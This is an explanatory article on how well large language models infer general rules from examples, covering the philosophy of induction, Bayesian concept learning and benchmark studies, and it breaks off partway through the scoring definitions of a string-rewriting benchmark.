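# Inductive reasoning in large language models: how well they infer general rules from a few observations

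## What is inductive reasoning, and how does it differ from the reasoning in maths and coding?

Inductive reasoning means inferring a general rule from particular observations. A child reasons inductively when they hear "walked", "jumped" and "played" and then add "-ed" to an unfamiliar verb. An inductive conclusion can be false even when every observation behind it is true, as when the same child says "goed".

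Large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, face problems of this kind whenever a user gives them a few examples without stating the rule. Much of their best-known progress is in mathematics and programming, where the reasoning is mostly deductive, meaning that it derives what must follow from given premises or rules. A model that does this well may still be poor at finding the rule itself, so researchers test the two skills separately.

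### A small task

Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Inductive Reasoning for Large Language Models*, illustrate induction with four pairs of number lists. Some hidden operation turns each list on the left into the list on the right:

- [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] → [5, 2, 3, 4, 1]
- [5, 9] → [9, 5]
- [3, 3, 4] → [4, 3, 3]
- [4, 1, 9, 8, 7, 0, 5, 3] → [3, 1, 9, 8, 7, 0, 5, 4]

Suppose a tester gives a new input, [6, 0, 2, 8]. A solver who has noticed that the first and last items swap places will answer [8, 0, 2, 6].

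The four pairs are the observations. The rule is the general relation that produced them, in this case "swap the first and last items". A hypothesis is a proposed rule that has not been established. The new input and its correct output form a held-out example, which follows the same rule but which the solver has not seen. The tester uses it to check whether the solver's answer generalises. The hypothesis space is the set of rules the solver will consider, which might include "swap the first and last items", "reverse the list" and "sort from largest to smallest". A solver whose hypothesis space does not include swaps will never find the rule, however many pairs it sees.

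Rules can describe things in the world as well as operations on numbers. In *Language Models as Inductive Reasoners*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022) work with facts in ordinary English. For example, the Venus flytrap, the pitcher plant and the sundew are all carnivorous and all trap their prey, so a carnivorous plant probably has a trapping structure. They require the conclusion of an inductive argument to go beyond the information in the premises, so that the premises cannot settle whether it is true, and to apply to more cases than the premises mention. The rule about plants meets both conditions because it covers species that nobody has described to the solver.

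Philosophers often use "induction" more widely. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Problem of Induction*, quotes a dictionary definition of induction as inference from particular instances to a general law and calls it too narrow for present-day usage. In the wider sense, induction also includes inferring the next case from past cases without first inferring a general law. The narrower sense is the useful one for language models because it distinguishes a system that has found a rule from one that has only produced a plausible next answer.

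### Why an induced rule is never certain

Without the two longest lists, only [5, 9] → [9, 5] and [3, 3, 4] → [4, 3, 3] remain. Swapping the first and last items fits both pairs, and so does reversing the whole list. The two rules always give the same result for lists of two or three items, so a hundred more pairs of that length would not show which rule is right. The results differ for [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], which swapping turns into [5, 2, 3, 4, 1] and reversing turns into [5, 4, 3, 2, 1].

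The longer lists rule out reversal, but more than one rule still fits. "Swap the ends of any list of up to eight items, and reverse any longer list" fits all four of the original pairs and differs from the plain swap only for lists of nine or more items. Further observations can raise that threshold, but a rule with a higher threshold will always fit. Some tests, such as those built on string-rewriting rules, supply enough examples to leave only one rule, but only because their designers first limit the hypothesis space.

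A rule is a real alternative to the original only if it makes a different prediction in at least one case. Chen and colleagues also give the sequence −1, 1, −1, 1 and so on, whose general term can be correctly written as (−1)ⁿ or cos(nπ). These formulas give the same value for every whole number n, so they describe the same rule, and a solver who picks either will predict every term correctly.

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, asked what justifies drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. In his example, as Henderson describes it in *The Problem of Induction*, bread of a certain appearance has always been nourishing, so we infer that the next loaf will be too. This inference assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which philosophers call the uniformity principle. Hume argued that nothing can support this principle. Logic cannot prove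 it, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction, and any argument from past experience to the future already assumes it. Hume did not deny that people make such inferences or that the inferences tend to work, but he attributed them to custom or habit rather than reason.

Nelson Goodman, a twentieth-century American philosopher, added a difficulty closer to the number lists, using a word he invented, "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines a thing as grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit these observations equally well but predict different colours for any emerald first examined after t. The list rule with a threshold at eight items has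 the same structure, with list length in place of time.

Goodman argued that "grue" cannot be ruled out just because its definition mentions a date, since which words need a date depends on the language one starts with. He defined "bleen" as blue if examined before t, and otherwise green. Someone whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green", as "examined before t and grue, or not so examined and bleen". Goodman explained the preference for "green" by what he called entrenchment. People have used "green" in many past predictions and "grue" in hardly any, so they choose the hypothesis with the better-established word. This describes how people choose, and Goodman did not offer it as a proof that they choose correctly.

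### How a learner can choose anyway

If a learner considered every rule that fits the observations equally plausible, it could not predict anything, because almost any prediction conflicts with at least one of those rules. A learner therefore needs a prior, which is how plausible it considers each rule before seeing the observations.

A common choice of prior favours short descriptions. "Swap the ends" is shorter than the same instruction with a threshold and a second operation attached. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025) builds such a preference into its formal account of induction, which starts from a set of examples, a hypothesis space and a measure of each hypothesis's complexity. One way to turn length into plausibility is to write each rule in binary digits and halve its prior for every extra digit, so that a rule ten digits longer starts out 1,024 times less plausible. But the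 length of a rule depends on the vocabulary available for writing it, so Goodman's point about "grue" also applies to the choice of language. The cognitive scientist Noah Goodman (a different Goodman), Tenenbaum and colleagues chose a language of logical rules in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (2008), and found that a learner reasoning over it matched people's judgments well in several classic experiments. Whether language models favour simple rules in the same way has to be tested by experiment.

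Bayes' rule combines the prior with the observations. For a hypothesis h and a set of observations X,

P(h | X) ∝ P(X | h) × P(h).

P(h) is the prior. P(X | h), the likelihood, is the probability of getting these observations if h is the true rule. Their product, scaled so that the values add up to one across all hypotheses, is the posterior, which is how plausible h is given the observations.

Joshua Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* studied this kind of inference with a number game. A hidden program accepts some whole numbers up to 100 and rejects the rest. The player sees a few accepted numbers, picked at random, and must judge which others the program would accept. Given 16, 8, 2 and 64, the eight people in the experiment overwhelmingly rated other powers of two as almost certain to be accepted and all other numbers as almost impossible. The four numbers don't prove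 that the rule is "powers of two", because they are also all even.

The preference can be explained by how likely the examples are under each rule. There are 50 even numbers from 1 to 100 but only six powers of two from 2 to 64. If each example is a random draw from the numbers the program accepts, the chance of drawing 16 is 1/50 if it accepts even numbers and 1/6 if it accepts powers of two. Each further draw multiplies the probability by 1/50 or 1/6 again.

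| Numbers seen | Likelihood under "even" | Likelihood under "powers of two" | Ratio in favour of "powers of two" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 8.3 |
| 16, 8 | 0.0004 | 0.028 | 69 |
| 16, 8, 2 | 0.000008 | 0.0046 | 579 |
| 16, 8, 2, 64 | 0.00000016 | 0.00077 | about 4,800 |

Tenenbaum named this the size principle: among the rules that fit, one with a smaller set gains exponentially on one with a larger set as examples accumulate. If the rule were "even", it would be a strange coincidence for four random draws all to be powers of two. Enough examples can therefore outweigh a strong initial preference for the larger set. Suppose a learner starts out considering "even" ten times as plausible as "powers of two". After seeing only the number 16, it still slightly favours "even", by 1.2 to 1, but after all four numbers it favours "powers of two" by about 480 to 1.

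All of this assumes that the examples are drawn at random from the numbers the rule accepts. If someone instead picks numbers from 1 to 100 without regard to the rule and then reports whether each one fits, 16, 8, 2 and 64 are equally likely to be picked under either hypothesis. The ratio therefore stays at 1 however many such examples are given, and only the prior can favour one hypothesis over the other. Gureckis Lab's *Bayesian Number Game*, an interactive version of the model, lets the user switch between these assumptions. The distinction matters for language models too, because people who write prompts and tests often choose their examples deliberately.

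Without a prior, the size principle would also favour implausible rules. Tenenbaum mentions the rule "all powers of two, except 32 or 4", which accepts exactly the four numbers seen, so its likelihood is about five times that of "all powers of two". People ignore it because they find it implausible from the start. Tenenbaum's model excludes it. The model's 5,083 hypotheses are familiar mathematical properties, such as odd numbers, squares and multiples of small numbers, together with every interval of consecutive numbers. Much of what a learner infers therefore depends on assumptions made before the first example arrives. Bayes' rule doesn't solve Hume's problem, since neither the prior nor the assumption about sampling comes from the observations.

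A Bayesian learner can average the predictions of all its hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities, instead of committing to one rule. In Gureckis Lab's version, after seeing only the number 16, the learner gives "powers of four" a probability of 0.33, "powers of two" 0.16 and "even" 0.02, with the rest spread over many other hypotheses. Its predictions are therefore graded, with a probability of 0.74 for 64, 0.34 for 32 and 0.15 for 17. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, one hypothesis has nearly all the weight, and the predictions become all-or-nothing. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which share no simple mathematical property, the weight is spread over many overlapping intervals, and the predicted probabilities fall with distance from the examples.

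So the same calculation can look like rule-following in one case and a judgment of similarity in another. Tenenbaum's full model explained 91% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 74% for a version based on similarity alone and 47% for one that always chose the smallest fitting rule. The experiment had only eight participants, though he reports similar patterns in two quite different domains, one of them word learning.

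### Deduction in maths and coding

In deductive reasoning, the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* applies this to a language model by requiring each intermediate step and the final answer to follow from the problem statement and the steps before it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a square with sides of 5 cm. Its diagonal is 5√2 cm, and examining more squares could not change that.

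A typical maths problem supplies its premises in the same way, and so does a code specification. "Return the list with its first and last items exchanged" states the rule outright. The programmer has to implement the rule, and a tester can run the program on any input and check the result against the specification.

Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) observe in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* that post-training for reasoning, which follows a model's initial training on text, typically concentrates on maths and coding because answers there can be verified. Many inductive problems lack a verifiable answer. When evidence is sparse and ambiguous, the best response may be a spread of probabilities over several conclusions, and good examples of that are hard to collect in bulk. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) similarly contrasts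 deterministic deduction with probabilistic induction. It describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check, as aimed mainly at deduction.

The same problem can be posed inductively or deductively. *MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) took simple sums from a well-known set of school maths problems and changed the rules of arithmetic behind them. A plus sign might mean multiplication, for instance, or every result might have a constant added. The model saw only worked examples in the inductive version, while the deductive prompt also described the altered rule. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, released in 2024, answered 81.7% of the problems correctly when given the rule and no examples, but 51.3% when the rule was hidden, even with 512 examples. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, did far better with hidden rules, scoring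 73.7% with eight examples and 87.7% with 512.

About 20 percentage points of such scores come from problems where ordinary arithmetic happens to give the right answer. For example, 2 + 2 is 4 whether the sign means addition or multiplication. When O'Brien and colleagues removed those cases, Qwen's score with hidden rules fell to 44.1% and its score with stated rules hardly moved, so the unadjusted figures understate the gap between the two. With few examples, the models tended to fall back on normal arithmetic, which is consistent with a strong prior that is wrong for the task. Grading is also difficult because a short list of examples can fit several rules, and a model that follows a valid but unintended one will lose marks.

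Maths and coding can also involve inductive reasoning. Mathematicians reason inductively when they form conjectures. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, and anyone who checked those forty cases might conjecture that it always is. But at n = 40 it equals 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Only a proof can rule out such exceptions, and proof is deductive, including "proof by mathematical induction", despite its name. A programming task is inductive when the programmer receives sample inputs and outputs instead of a specification, as in several of the benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' survey.

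Inductive tasks also include deductive steps. Once a solver has chosen the rule "swap the ends", it follows with certainty that [6, 0, 2, 8] becomes [8, 0, 2, 6]. Checking a hypothesis against a known pair is also deductive. A model that gets a held-out example wrong may therefore have induced the wrong rule, or induced the right one and applied it incorrectly. Scoring only final answers does not distinguish between these failures.

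### Where a language model can generalise

A language model can generalise from observations during training, from examples in its prompt, or by writing out hypotheses and testing them. Evidence for one of these abilities is only weak evidence for the others, because they use different observations and store the result in different places.

During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions fit the training text. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) argues that this process is inductive because the texts are particular instances and the trained model amounts to a massive collection of probabilistic laws connecting one stretch of text with the next. No person writes these laws, and they remain in the weights for every later conversation. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested a more demanding case by further training models on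 documents that contained only indirect information about a hidden quantity or structure. The models could sometimes infer it and put it into words, but results varied a great deal and depended on the wording of the prompt, especially when the hidden structure was complex.

In-context learning is when a trained model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. If a user pastes in the four pairs of lists and then [6, 0, 2, 8], and the model continues with [8, 0, 2, 6], it has learned in context. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) explains this in terms close to Tenenbaum's. Training text comes from many underlying concepts, so a model that predicts it well must infer which concept a passage comes from. The model can infer the task from a prompt of examples in the same way, and its prediction is an average over the possible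 concepts, weighted by how well each one accounts for the prompt. On this view, the model gets its prior from training and uses the prompt as its observations.

Researchers disagree about whether in-context learning counts as induction. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* treats it as the main form of inductive reasoning in language models. Chen and colleagues class it as analogy, which goes from particular cases to another particular case, and leave most of the research on it out of their survey. The answer depends largely on whether the model forms a rule from the examples and applies it, or uses neighbour-based inference, which answers the new case by analogy with the most similar examples without forming a rule. The two methods can give the same answer on a held-out example that resembles the ones in the prompt, but they give different answers on cases that look different, such as a list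 of thirty items after examples of two or three.

A model can also write out some of its reasoning before it answers. This text is called its chain of thought, and a reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long one. Given the number lists, such a model might write "reverse the list", find that this works for [3, 3, 4] but fails for [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], discard it, then try "swap the ends" and confirm that all four pairs fit. Software outside the model can organise the same cycle by asking for several hypotheses, running each one as a program on the known pairs and returning the failures for revision. Chen and colleagues propose scoring a hypothesis by its observation coverage, the share of the known pairs that it reproduces, which is two out of four for "reverse the list".

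Written hypotheses are useful because a person or a program can check them one at a time. However, writing more of them does not necessarily lead to better rules. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) report that the reasoning models they tested often did worse at finding hidden rules than models that answered directly.

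## Can models state the rules they use, and use the rules they state?

When researchers report that a language model solved a rule-finding task, they may mean that it predicted the outputs of held-out examples, that it stated the correct rule, or that it correctly applied a rule already in front of it. A model can do any one of these and fail at another. Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, give an example with number lists:

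- [97, 97, 97, 97] → [97, 97, 97]
- [4, 4, 4] → [4, 4]
- [33, 0, 4, 1, 2, 24, 66] → []
- [76, 42, 17, 76, 17] → [76, 17]

One person who saw these pairs wrote that the output keeps only the numbers that repeat an earlier one. The rule from OpenAI's GPT-4 was, in effect, to remove the last copy of each number. Both rules fit all four pairs, but they differ on [1, 2, 2, 1], which becomes [2, 1] under the person's rule and [1, 2] under GPT-4's.

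Suppose the person's rule is the intended one. A model that has inferred the other rule will still get [6, 6, 3] right even though it states the wrong rule, because both rules give [6]. On [1, 2, 2, 1], it will apply its rule correctly and give the wrong answer, [1, 2]. Another model might state the intended rule, make a mistake in applying it, and also answer [1, 2].

Researchers can count correct predictions in two ways. If a task is one hidden rule with its examples, and aᵢ is the share of held-out cases that a model gets right in task i, then for N tasks:

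raw accuracy = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N) / N

task accuracy = (number of tasks with aᵢ = 1) / N

A model that gets nine out of ten cases right in every task has a raw accuracy of 90% but a task accuracy of zero, because task accuracy counts only tasks in which every case is right. Qiu and colleagues consider task accuracy the better sign of induction, since a model that has inferred the rule should solve every case. But errors in applying a rule also lower task accuracy quickly. A model that infers every rule correctly but independently misapplies it in 5% of cases would complete only about 60% of tasks with ten held-out cases.

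### Letting a program apply the rule

To judge GPT-4's rules separately from its ability to apply them, Qiu and colleagues used an interpreter, a program that takes the model's rule and works out what it gives for each held-out case. The interpreter never saw the examples, so the rule had to contain everything it needed. They tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on four sets of problems:

- ACRE (100 tasks): work out which objects switch on a light.
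- MiniSCAN (100 tasks): translate commands in made-up words into sequences of colours. The rule is a small grammar.
- List Functions (250 tasks): transform lists of numbers, as in the example above.
- MiniARC (130 tasks): transform 5×5 grids of coloured cells.

For lists and grids, GPT-4 wrote its rule in English and then translated it into Python for the interpreter to run. It proposed five rules at a time and had up to three rounds to revise the best one after seeing which examples that rule got wrong. Each cell in the table gives raw accuracy, then task accuracy, in per cent.

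| Problem set | GPT-4 answers directly | Interpreter applies GPT-4's rules | GPT-4 applies its own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 64.0 / 28.0 | 82.5 / 59.0 | 77.8 / 47.0 |
| MiniSCAN | 61.7 / 0.0 | 93.3 / 85.0 | 67.6 / 0.0 |
| List Functions | 65.1 / 39.6 | 71.2 / 61.2 | 65.8 / 50.0 |
| MiniARC | 33.1 / 13.8 | 18.7 / 14.6 | 10.8 / 5.4 |

In MiniSCAN, the grammars GPT-4 wrote solved 85% of tasks when a parser applied them and none when GPT-4 applied them itself. Asking it to think step by step did not help. Qiu and colleagues concluded that language models were very good at proposing hypotheses but often could not apply them. They found similar gaps in GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B on tasks where those models produced usable rules.

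The zero for MiniSCAN overstates the failure, because GPT-4 got about two thirds of the individual cases right with its own grammars. If its errors were independent, that rate would leave only about 2% of ten-case tasks fully correct. The revision process had also selected rules that worked in the interpreter, and GPT-4 may have read a loosely worded rule differently than the interpreter did. The comparison with direct answers isn't quite fair either, because GPT-4 got no feedback when it answered directly.

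Raw accuracy followed the opposite pattern on MiniARC, where GPT-4 predicted a third of the held-out grids correctly but its stated rules produced fewer than a fifth of them. In one puzzle resembling Tetris, a person wrote that the object drops and any full row disappears, while GPT-4 wrote a list of conditions for changing individual cells. GPT-4 also tended to repair a failed rule by adding an exception. For instance, it changed "remove the value 2" to a rule that removes 6 if the list contains it and otherwise removes 2. Such an exception can make a rule fit more of the examples without bringing it any closer to the hidden rule.

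Stated rules had an advantage on unfamiliar cases. When Qiu and colleagues tested lists longer than any in the examples, accuracy fell more when the model answered directly than when an interpreter ran the model's stated rules.

### Is induction the easy part?

In *Inductive or Deductive?* (2024), Cheng, Yang and colleagues concluded that deduction is harder than induction for language models. In their method, SolverLearner, a model receives eight examples and writes a Python function that turns the inputs into the outputs, or describes the pattern if the task is about word order. Code outside the model then applies the function to held-out cases.

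The tasks covered addition in five number bases, five word orders, seven ways of mapping compass directions onto coordinates, and three ciphers. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 100% in all 20 conditions. When the prompt instead stated the rule and GPT-4 had to work out the answers itself, it scored 60% in base 8, 55% in base 11, and zero on the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places.

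However, these rules were very easy to find. The arithmetic prompt included an instruction to determine which base the examples used, so the model had to find only one number. One example, 76 + 76 = 174, is enough to find it. Six plus six is twelve, and the sum ends in 4, so dividing twelve by the base must leave a remainder of 4, which means the base divides 8. The digit 7 appears, so the base is at least 8, and must therefore be 8. The word-order task is similar, because a subject, a verb and an object can be arranged in only six orders. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the arithmetic task would become overwhelmingly complex if the model had to consider every rule that fits the examples, not just every base.

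Besides the rule, the two conditions differed in how answers were calculated. SolverLearner used Python, whereas a model given the rule had to calculate without running code. In a separate check, Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 code that gave perfect results when Python ran it, but the model worked out only 20% of the base 9 answers correctly from that code. This shows that the model was bad at unfamiliar arithmetic, but it doesn't show that induction is easy.

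Some apparent deduction failures may also come from incomplete instructions. In the coordinates task, the prompt included a chair's direction (east) but not its distance, and the expected answer placed it against the wall. GPT-4 scored 12% on this task even with ordinary compass directions, but 100% once the prompt included examples.

Other models sometimes missed even these simple rules. GPT-3.5's functions failed completely in four of the seven coordinate systems. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, released in early 2024, wrote functions that scored zero in bases 8 and 9, although it got 71% of base 8 sums right when told the base.

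O'Brien and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with their altered arithmetic, where many more changes are possible. In one variant, a trigonometric value replaces the first number in each sum. Qwen2.5 72B got 99.6% of these problems right when the prompt stated the rule, but 30.7% when it gave only examples. The gap was much smaller when the rule was to convert results to another number base (43.6% against 36.0%), because the model often failed to apply that rule even when the prompt stated it.

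To find out why answers were wrong, they used another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to turn each explanation into code. With 512 examples, at most 4% of any model's wrong answers came with a correct rule, so the errors came overwhelmingly from wrong rules rather than from misapplying correct ones. Models generally did better when given the rule. GPT-5 was the exception, scoring 83.7% with the rule and no examples, slightly below its score with 512 examples and no rule.

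The two studies are compatible, because finding a rule is hard when there are many candidates, and applying one is hard when it takes many steps or an unfamiliar calculation. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) shows that a model can fail to apply even a trivial rule. The prompt told Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, to decide whether all the numbers in a sequence are positive by scanning from left to right and switching its answer to "false" at the first counterexample. This helped on short and medium sequences, but accuracy collapsed as the sequences got longer.

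### Rules that are hard to write down

An interpreter can only apply a rule that it can run, but many general rules are ordinary sentences, such as the earlier one that a carnivorous plant probably has a trapping structure. That rule comes from DEER, which Yang and colleagues built to test such rules. The dataset contains about 1,200 pairs of a rule and a supporting fact, on topics from zoology to history. An expert wrote the rules and collected six real passages for each, and graduate students judged 95.5% of the pairs correct.

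Scoring is harder here because no program can run the model's sentence on new plants. One of DEER's automatic measures, METEOR, compares the model's wording with the expert's. This can mislead, since adding "no" before "trapping structure" would reverse the meaning but leave most of the words the same. Yang and colleagues therefore also had a person label whether each rule agrees with the facts, holds in reality, goes beyond the facts and says something non-trivial. A rule can agree with all the facts supplied without holding in reality, because an imaginary explanation may fit them too.

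*On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on scientific patterns that can't be written as equations. Three of its seven tasks involved DNA. Cells read DNA in groups of three letters called codons, most of which stand for an amino acid. Two of the tasks used a shuffled version of the table that links codons to amino acids. The model saw five translated sequences, then had to translate another in one task and write out the whole table in the other. In the third DNA task, it had to work out how one sequence had been changed into another, for example by reversal. The four chemistry tasks were designing a molecule from a description, describing a molecule, predicting the product of a reaction, and converting between chemical names and formulas.

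Models answered either directly or after stating a hypothesis, which they then applied themselves. Having to state a rule lowered the average score of all three main models:

| Model | Direct answer | Rule first, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.4% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8% | 38.7% |

The drop did not occur in every task. Gemini got better at describing molecules, for example, but much worse at predicting reactions, where its score fell from 54% to 35%. Most of the chemistry tasks had only 30 questions, so a few answers could change a score substantially. Because the models applied their own hypotheses, the averages do not show whether the models stated bad rules or misapplied good ones.

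In chemistry, there may also be no short rule to state. Five reactions are hardly enough to predict a sixth, but a model that answers directly can use whatever chemistry it learned in training. Prior knowledge mattered in biology, where GPT-4.1 scored 82% when writing out the real codon table and 13% when writing out a shuffled one.

*Think Through a Bottleneck (2026)* suggests that stating a rule can also hurt because putting a pattern into words discards details the model needs later. In its tests on language puzzles, models had to work with purely verbal rules. When they repeatedly revised those rules using their own attempts to apply them, they often did worse than when they answered the original question directly. This fits the explanation, but the same model again both wrote and applied the rules.

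*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) tested the rules that models stated by having a program run them. Each example described an item by attributes with low, medium or high values, and a hidden rule sorted the items into two classes. Each model saw 100 or 200 examples, enough to determine the rule. Four open models from 2024 and early 2025 classified 67% to 83% of held-out items correctly, but their stated rules classified only 50% to 63% correctly, and guessing would get 50%. For about a third of the items a model classified correctly, its stated rule gave the wrong class.

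Training can also produce one ability without the other. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B only to state rules. It then stated 96% of new rules correctly, but the accuracy of its direct predictions fell from 64% to 50%, no better than guessing. When they trained it on both skills, it stated 97% of the rules and predicted 98% of the cases correctly.

Stating rules and using them do tend to go together across a wider range of behaviour. *HERO'S JOURNEY (2026)* had models and people work out rules in text games. Those who stated the rules better also tended to play more efficiently, with a rank correlation of 0.54 for models and 0.85 for people, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. The correlation is weaker for models, so they may also succeed in other ways, such as by retrieving examples they had already seen.

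### Stating a rule learned in training

In the studies described so far, the examples were in the prompt. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues instead spread them across thousands of training documents, then asked the models what they had learned without including any of those documents in the prompt.

Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict the values of 19 functions, such as x + 14, or x divided by 3 and rounded down. Each function had a meaningless name, and a typical training document was a short program that printed the function's value for a single input. Although none of the 96,000 documents defined a function, the model could write a correct Python definition for most of the simple ones when asked, without any chain of thought. It struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition. It could also often work backwards from an output to the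 input, although it had only seen them in the other order.

The baseline, meant to rule out lucky guesses, was how often the model gave the same definition when asked about a different function's name. Picking at random among the 19 definitions would give the right one about 5% of the time.

In another experiment, the documents gave only the distance and direction from places such as "City 50337" to known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 named the hidden city correctly 56% of the time. No single document identified the city, so the model had to combine evidence from many documents with its knowledge of geography.

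The models learned less than they did from fine-tuning when up to 200 of the documents were in the prompt and they had to answer without a chain of thought. GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities from the prompt, though it learned something about the functions. This does not show that fine-tuning is generally the better way to learn a rule, because Treutlein and colleagues chose the tasks to demonstrate learning from training and did not try to improve the prompts. Fine-tuning also took about 5,000 documents per function, far more than the handful of observations in most tests of induction. When each document used one of two unnamed functions without indicating which, the models were poor at identifying the pair, though better than chance.

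Later researchers found that models can also describe patterns in their own trained behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning (2025)* recounts that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on choices that always favoured the risky option, and the models could then report that they were risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences (2026)* mentions that a model trained on insecure code similarly described the code it wrote as insecure. *Out-of-Context Abduction (2025)* counts such self-reports as induction because the model infers a common pattern from many training examples.

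The rules that models state need checking like any other hypothesis. In *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025), Huang, Zhu and colleagues argue that models produce both correct generalisations and false claims by the same mechanism, associating concepts during training. In their experiments on five language models, which of the two resulted depended on whether the associated concepts were causally related. So a model may state a rule fluently because two things appeared together in its training, even if they are unrelated.

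### What a test of induction has to separate

To measure induction on its own, a test must give enough examples to rule out all but one of the candidate rules its designer allows. The rule should also be new, so that the model cannot recall it. For example, a test could use a shuffled codon table instead of the real one.

The tester then needs the model's rule in a form that something other than the model can apply, and held-out cases on which likely wrong rules give different answers from the correct one. In the opening example, [1, 2, 2, 1] can separate the two rules, but [6, 6, 3] cannot. To measure how well the model applies a rule, the tester should give it the correct rule and the same cases. The model should be able to run code in both conditions or in neither.

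A model's direct predictions on new cases need to be scored separately from the rules it states, as in the 2025 benchmark MIRAGE. A model that predicts well but states a bad rule may be using a rule it cannot put into words, or it may be using neighbour-based inference, which relies on similar examples instead of a rule. Testing the model on cases unlike the examples can help distinguish these two possibilities.

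## Do models recover a rule when the examples are enough to determine it?

When several rules fit the examples, a model marked wrong may only have chosen another valid rule. *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using rules for which mathematicians have worked out exactly which examples are enough to determine them. Of the six models tested, all from 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini did best. It nearly always succeeded when the rules depended on one neighbouring letter, but failed more than half the time when they depended on three.

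### Rules that rewrite strings

Each task has a hidden function that turns one string of letters into another. One such function changes an a to b if the letter before it is b and leaves every other letter alone, so ba becomes bb. Hua and colleagues write this rule as b ∘ a → b, giving the context, the affected letter and its replacement. Rules can also delete letters, such as an a that follows another a, so aa becomes a. Some functions combine several rules.

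In a rule with window size k, the output at each position depends only on the current letter and up to k − 1 others. For example, the rule "a becomes b after b" has k = 2 because the output depends on the current letter and the one before it.

The rule is still ambiguous, because "after b" could refer to the original string or to the output so far. The two readings give different results for baa:

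- **If the rule reads the input**, the first a follows a b and becomes b. The second a follows an a in the original string, so it stays the same. The result is bba.
- **If the rule reads the output**, the first a again becomes b. The second a now follows that new b, so it also becomes b. The result is bbb.

Functions that read the input are Input Strictly Local (ISL), and functions that read their own output are Output Strictly Local (OSL). Formally, f is ISL with window k if, for any two strings u₁ and u₂,

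SUFFᵏ⁻¹(u₁) = SUFFᵏ⁻¹(u₂) implies TAILS(u₁) = TAILS(u₂).

Here SUFFᵏ⁻¹(u) is the last k − 1 letters of u, and TAILS(u) lists what f adds to its output for every possible continuation of u. If two strings end in the same k − 1 letters, f therefore adds the same output for any given continuation. The definition of OSL instead compares the last k − 1 letters of the outputs, f(u₁) and f(u₂).

A left OSL function starts at the beginning of the string, as in the example above. A right OSL function starts at the end and uses the output already produced to the right of each symbol. If "a becomes b before b" is a right OSL rule, aab becomes bbb, because the change spreads leftwards from the final b.

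### Why six pairs can be enough

For an alphabet of a and b and a window of k = 2, Hua and colleagues use every string of one or two letters. The rule "a becomes b after b" gives these six pairs:

- a → a
- b → b
- aa → aa
- ab → ab
- ba → bb
- bb → bb

A characteristic sample is a set of examples from which a known algorithm is guaranteed to recover the function. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

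The six pairs are sufficient because they show what happens to each letter at the start of a string and after each possible preceding letter, and an ISL function with k = 2 cannot depend on anything else. For example, b gives b and ba gives bb, so an a after a b must produce a b. Similarly, a gives a and aa gives aa, so an a after an a stays the same. The pairs therefore determine the output for every longer string, including bba for baa.

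However, the argument assumes that the solver knows the function is ISL and that k = 2. The left OSL version of the rule produces the same six pairs, so the pairs give no reason to prefer bba to bbb. A larger window would allow more possibilities, such as an additional rule that turns b into a after aa, which would not affect any two-letter string. Hua and colleagues therefore state the function class, k and the alphabet in the prompt, which fixes the hypothesis space so that only one function in it fits the sample.

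The sample grows quickly with k. An ISL function with four letters and k = 4 needs 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 pairs, and most of them may show no change. In one example with k = 3, the rule is "b becomes a after ba", and only one of the 15 pairs, counting the empty string, shows a change (bab → baa). With k = 4, an ISL rule that needs three letters of context changes only one of the 340 strings.

### How the benchmark scores an answer

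Hua and colleagues randomly generated ten functions for each combination of function class, window size, number of letters and number of rules. They asked the models to reason step by step and then give the shortest list of rules that reproduced the pairs. Each function has only one shortest list, so a program can compare it with the model's answer.

If R is the correct list and P is the model's list, the three measures are:

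recall = |R ∩ P| / |R|

precision = |R ∩ P| / |P|

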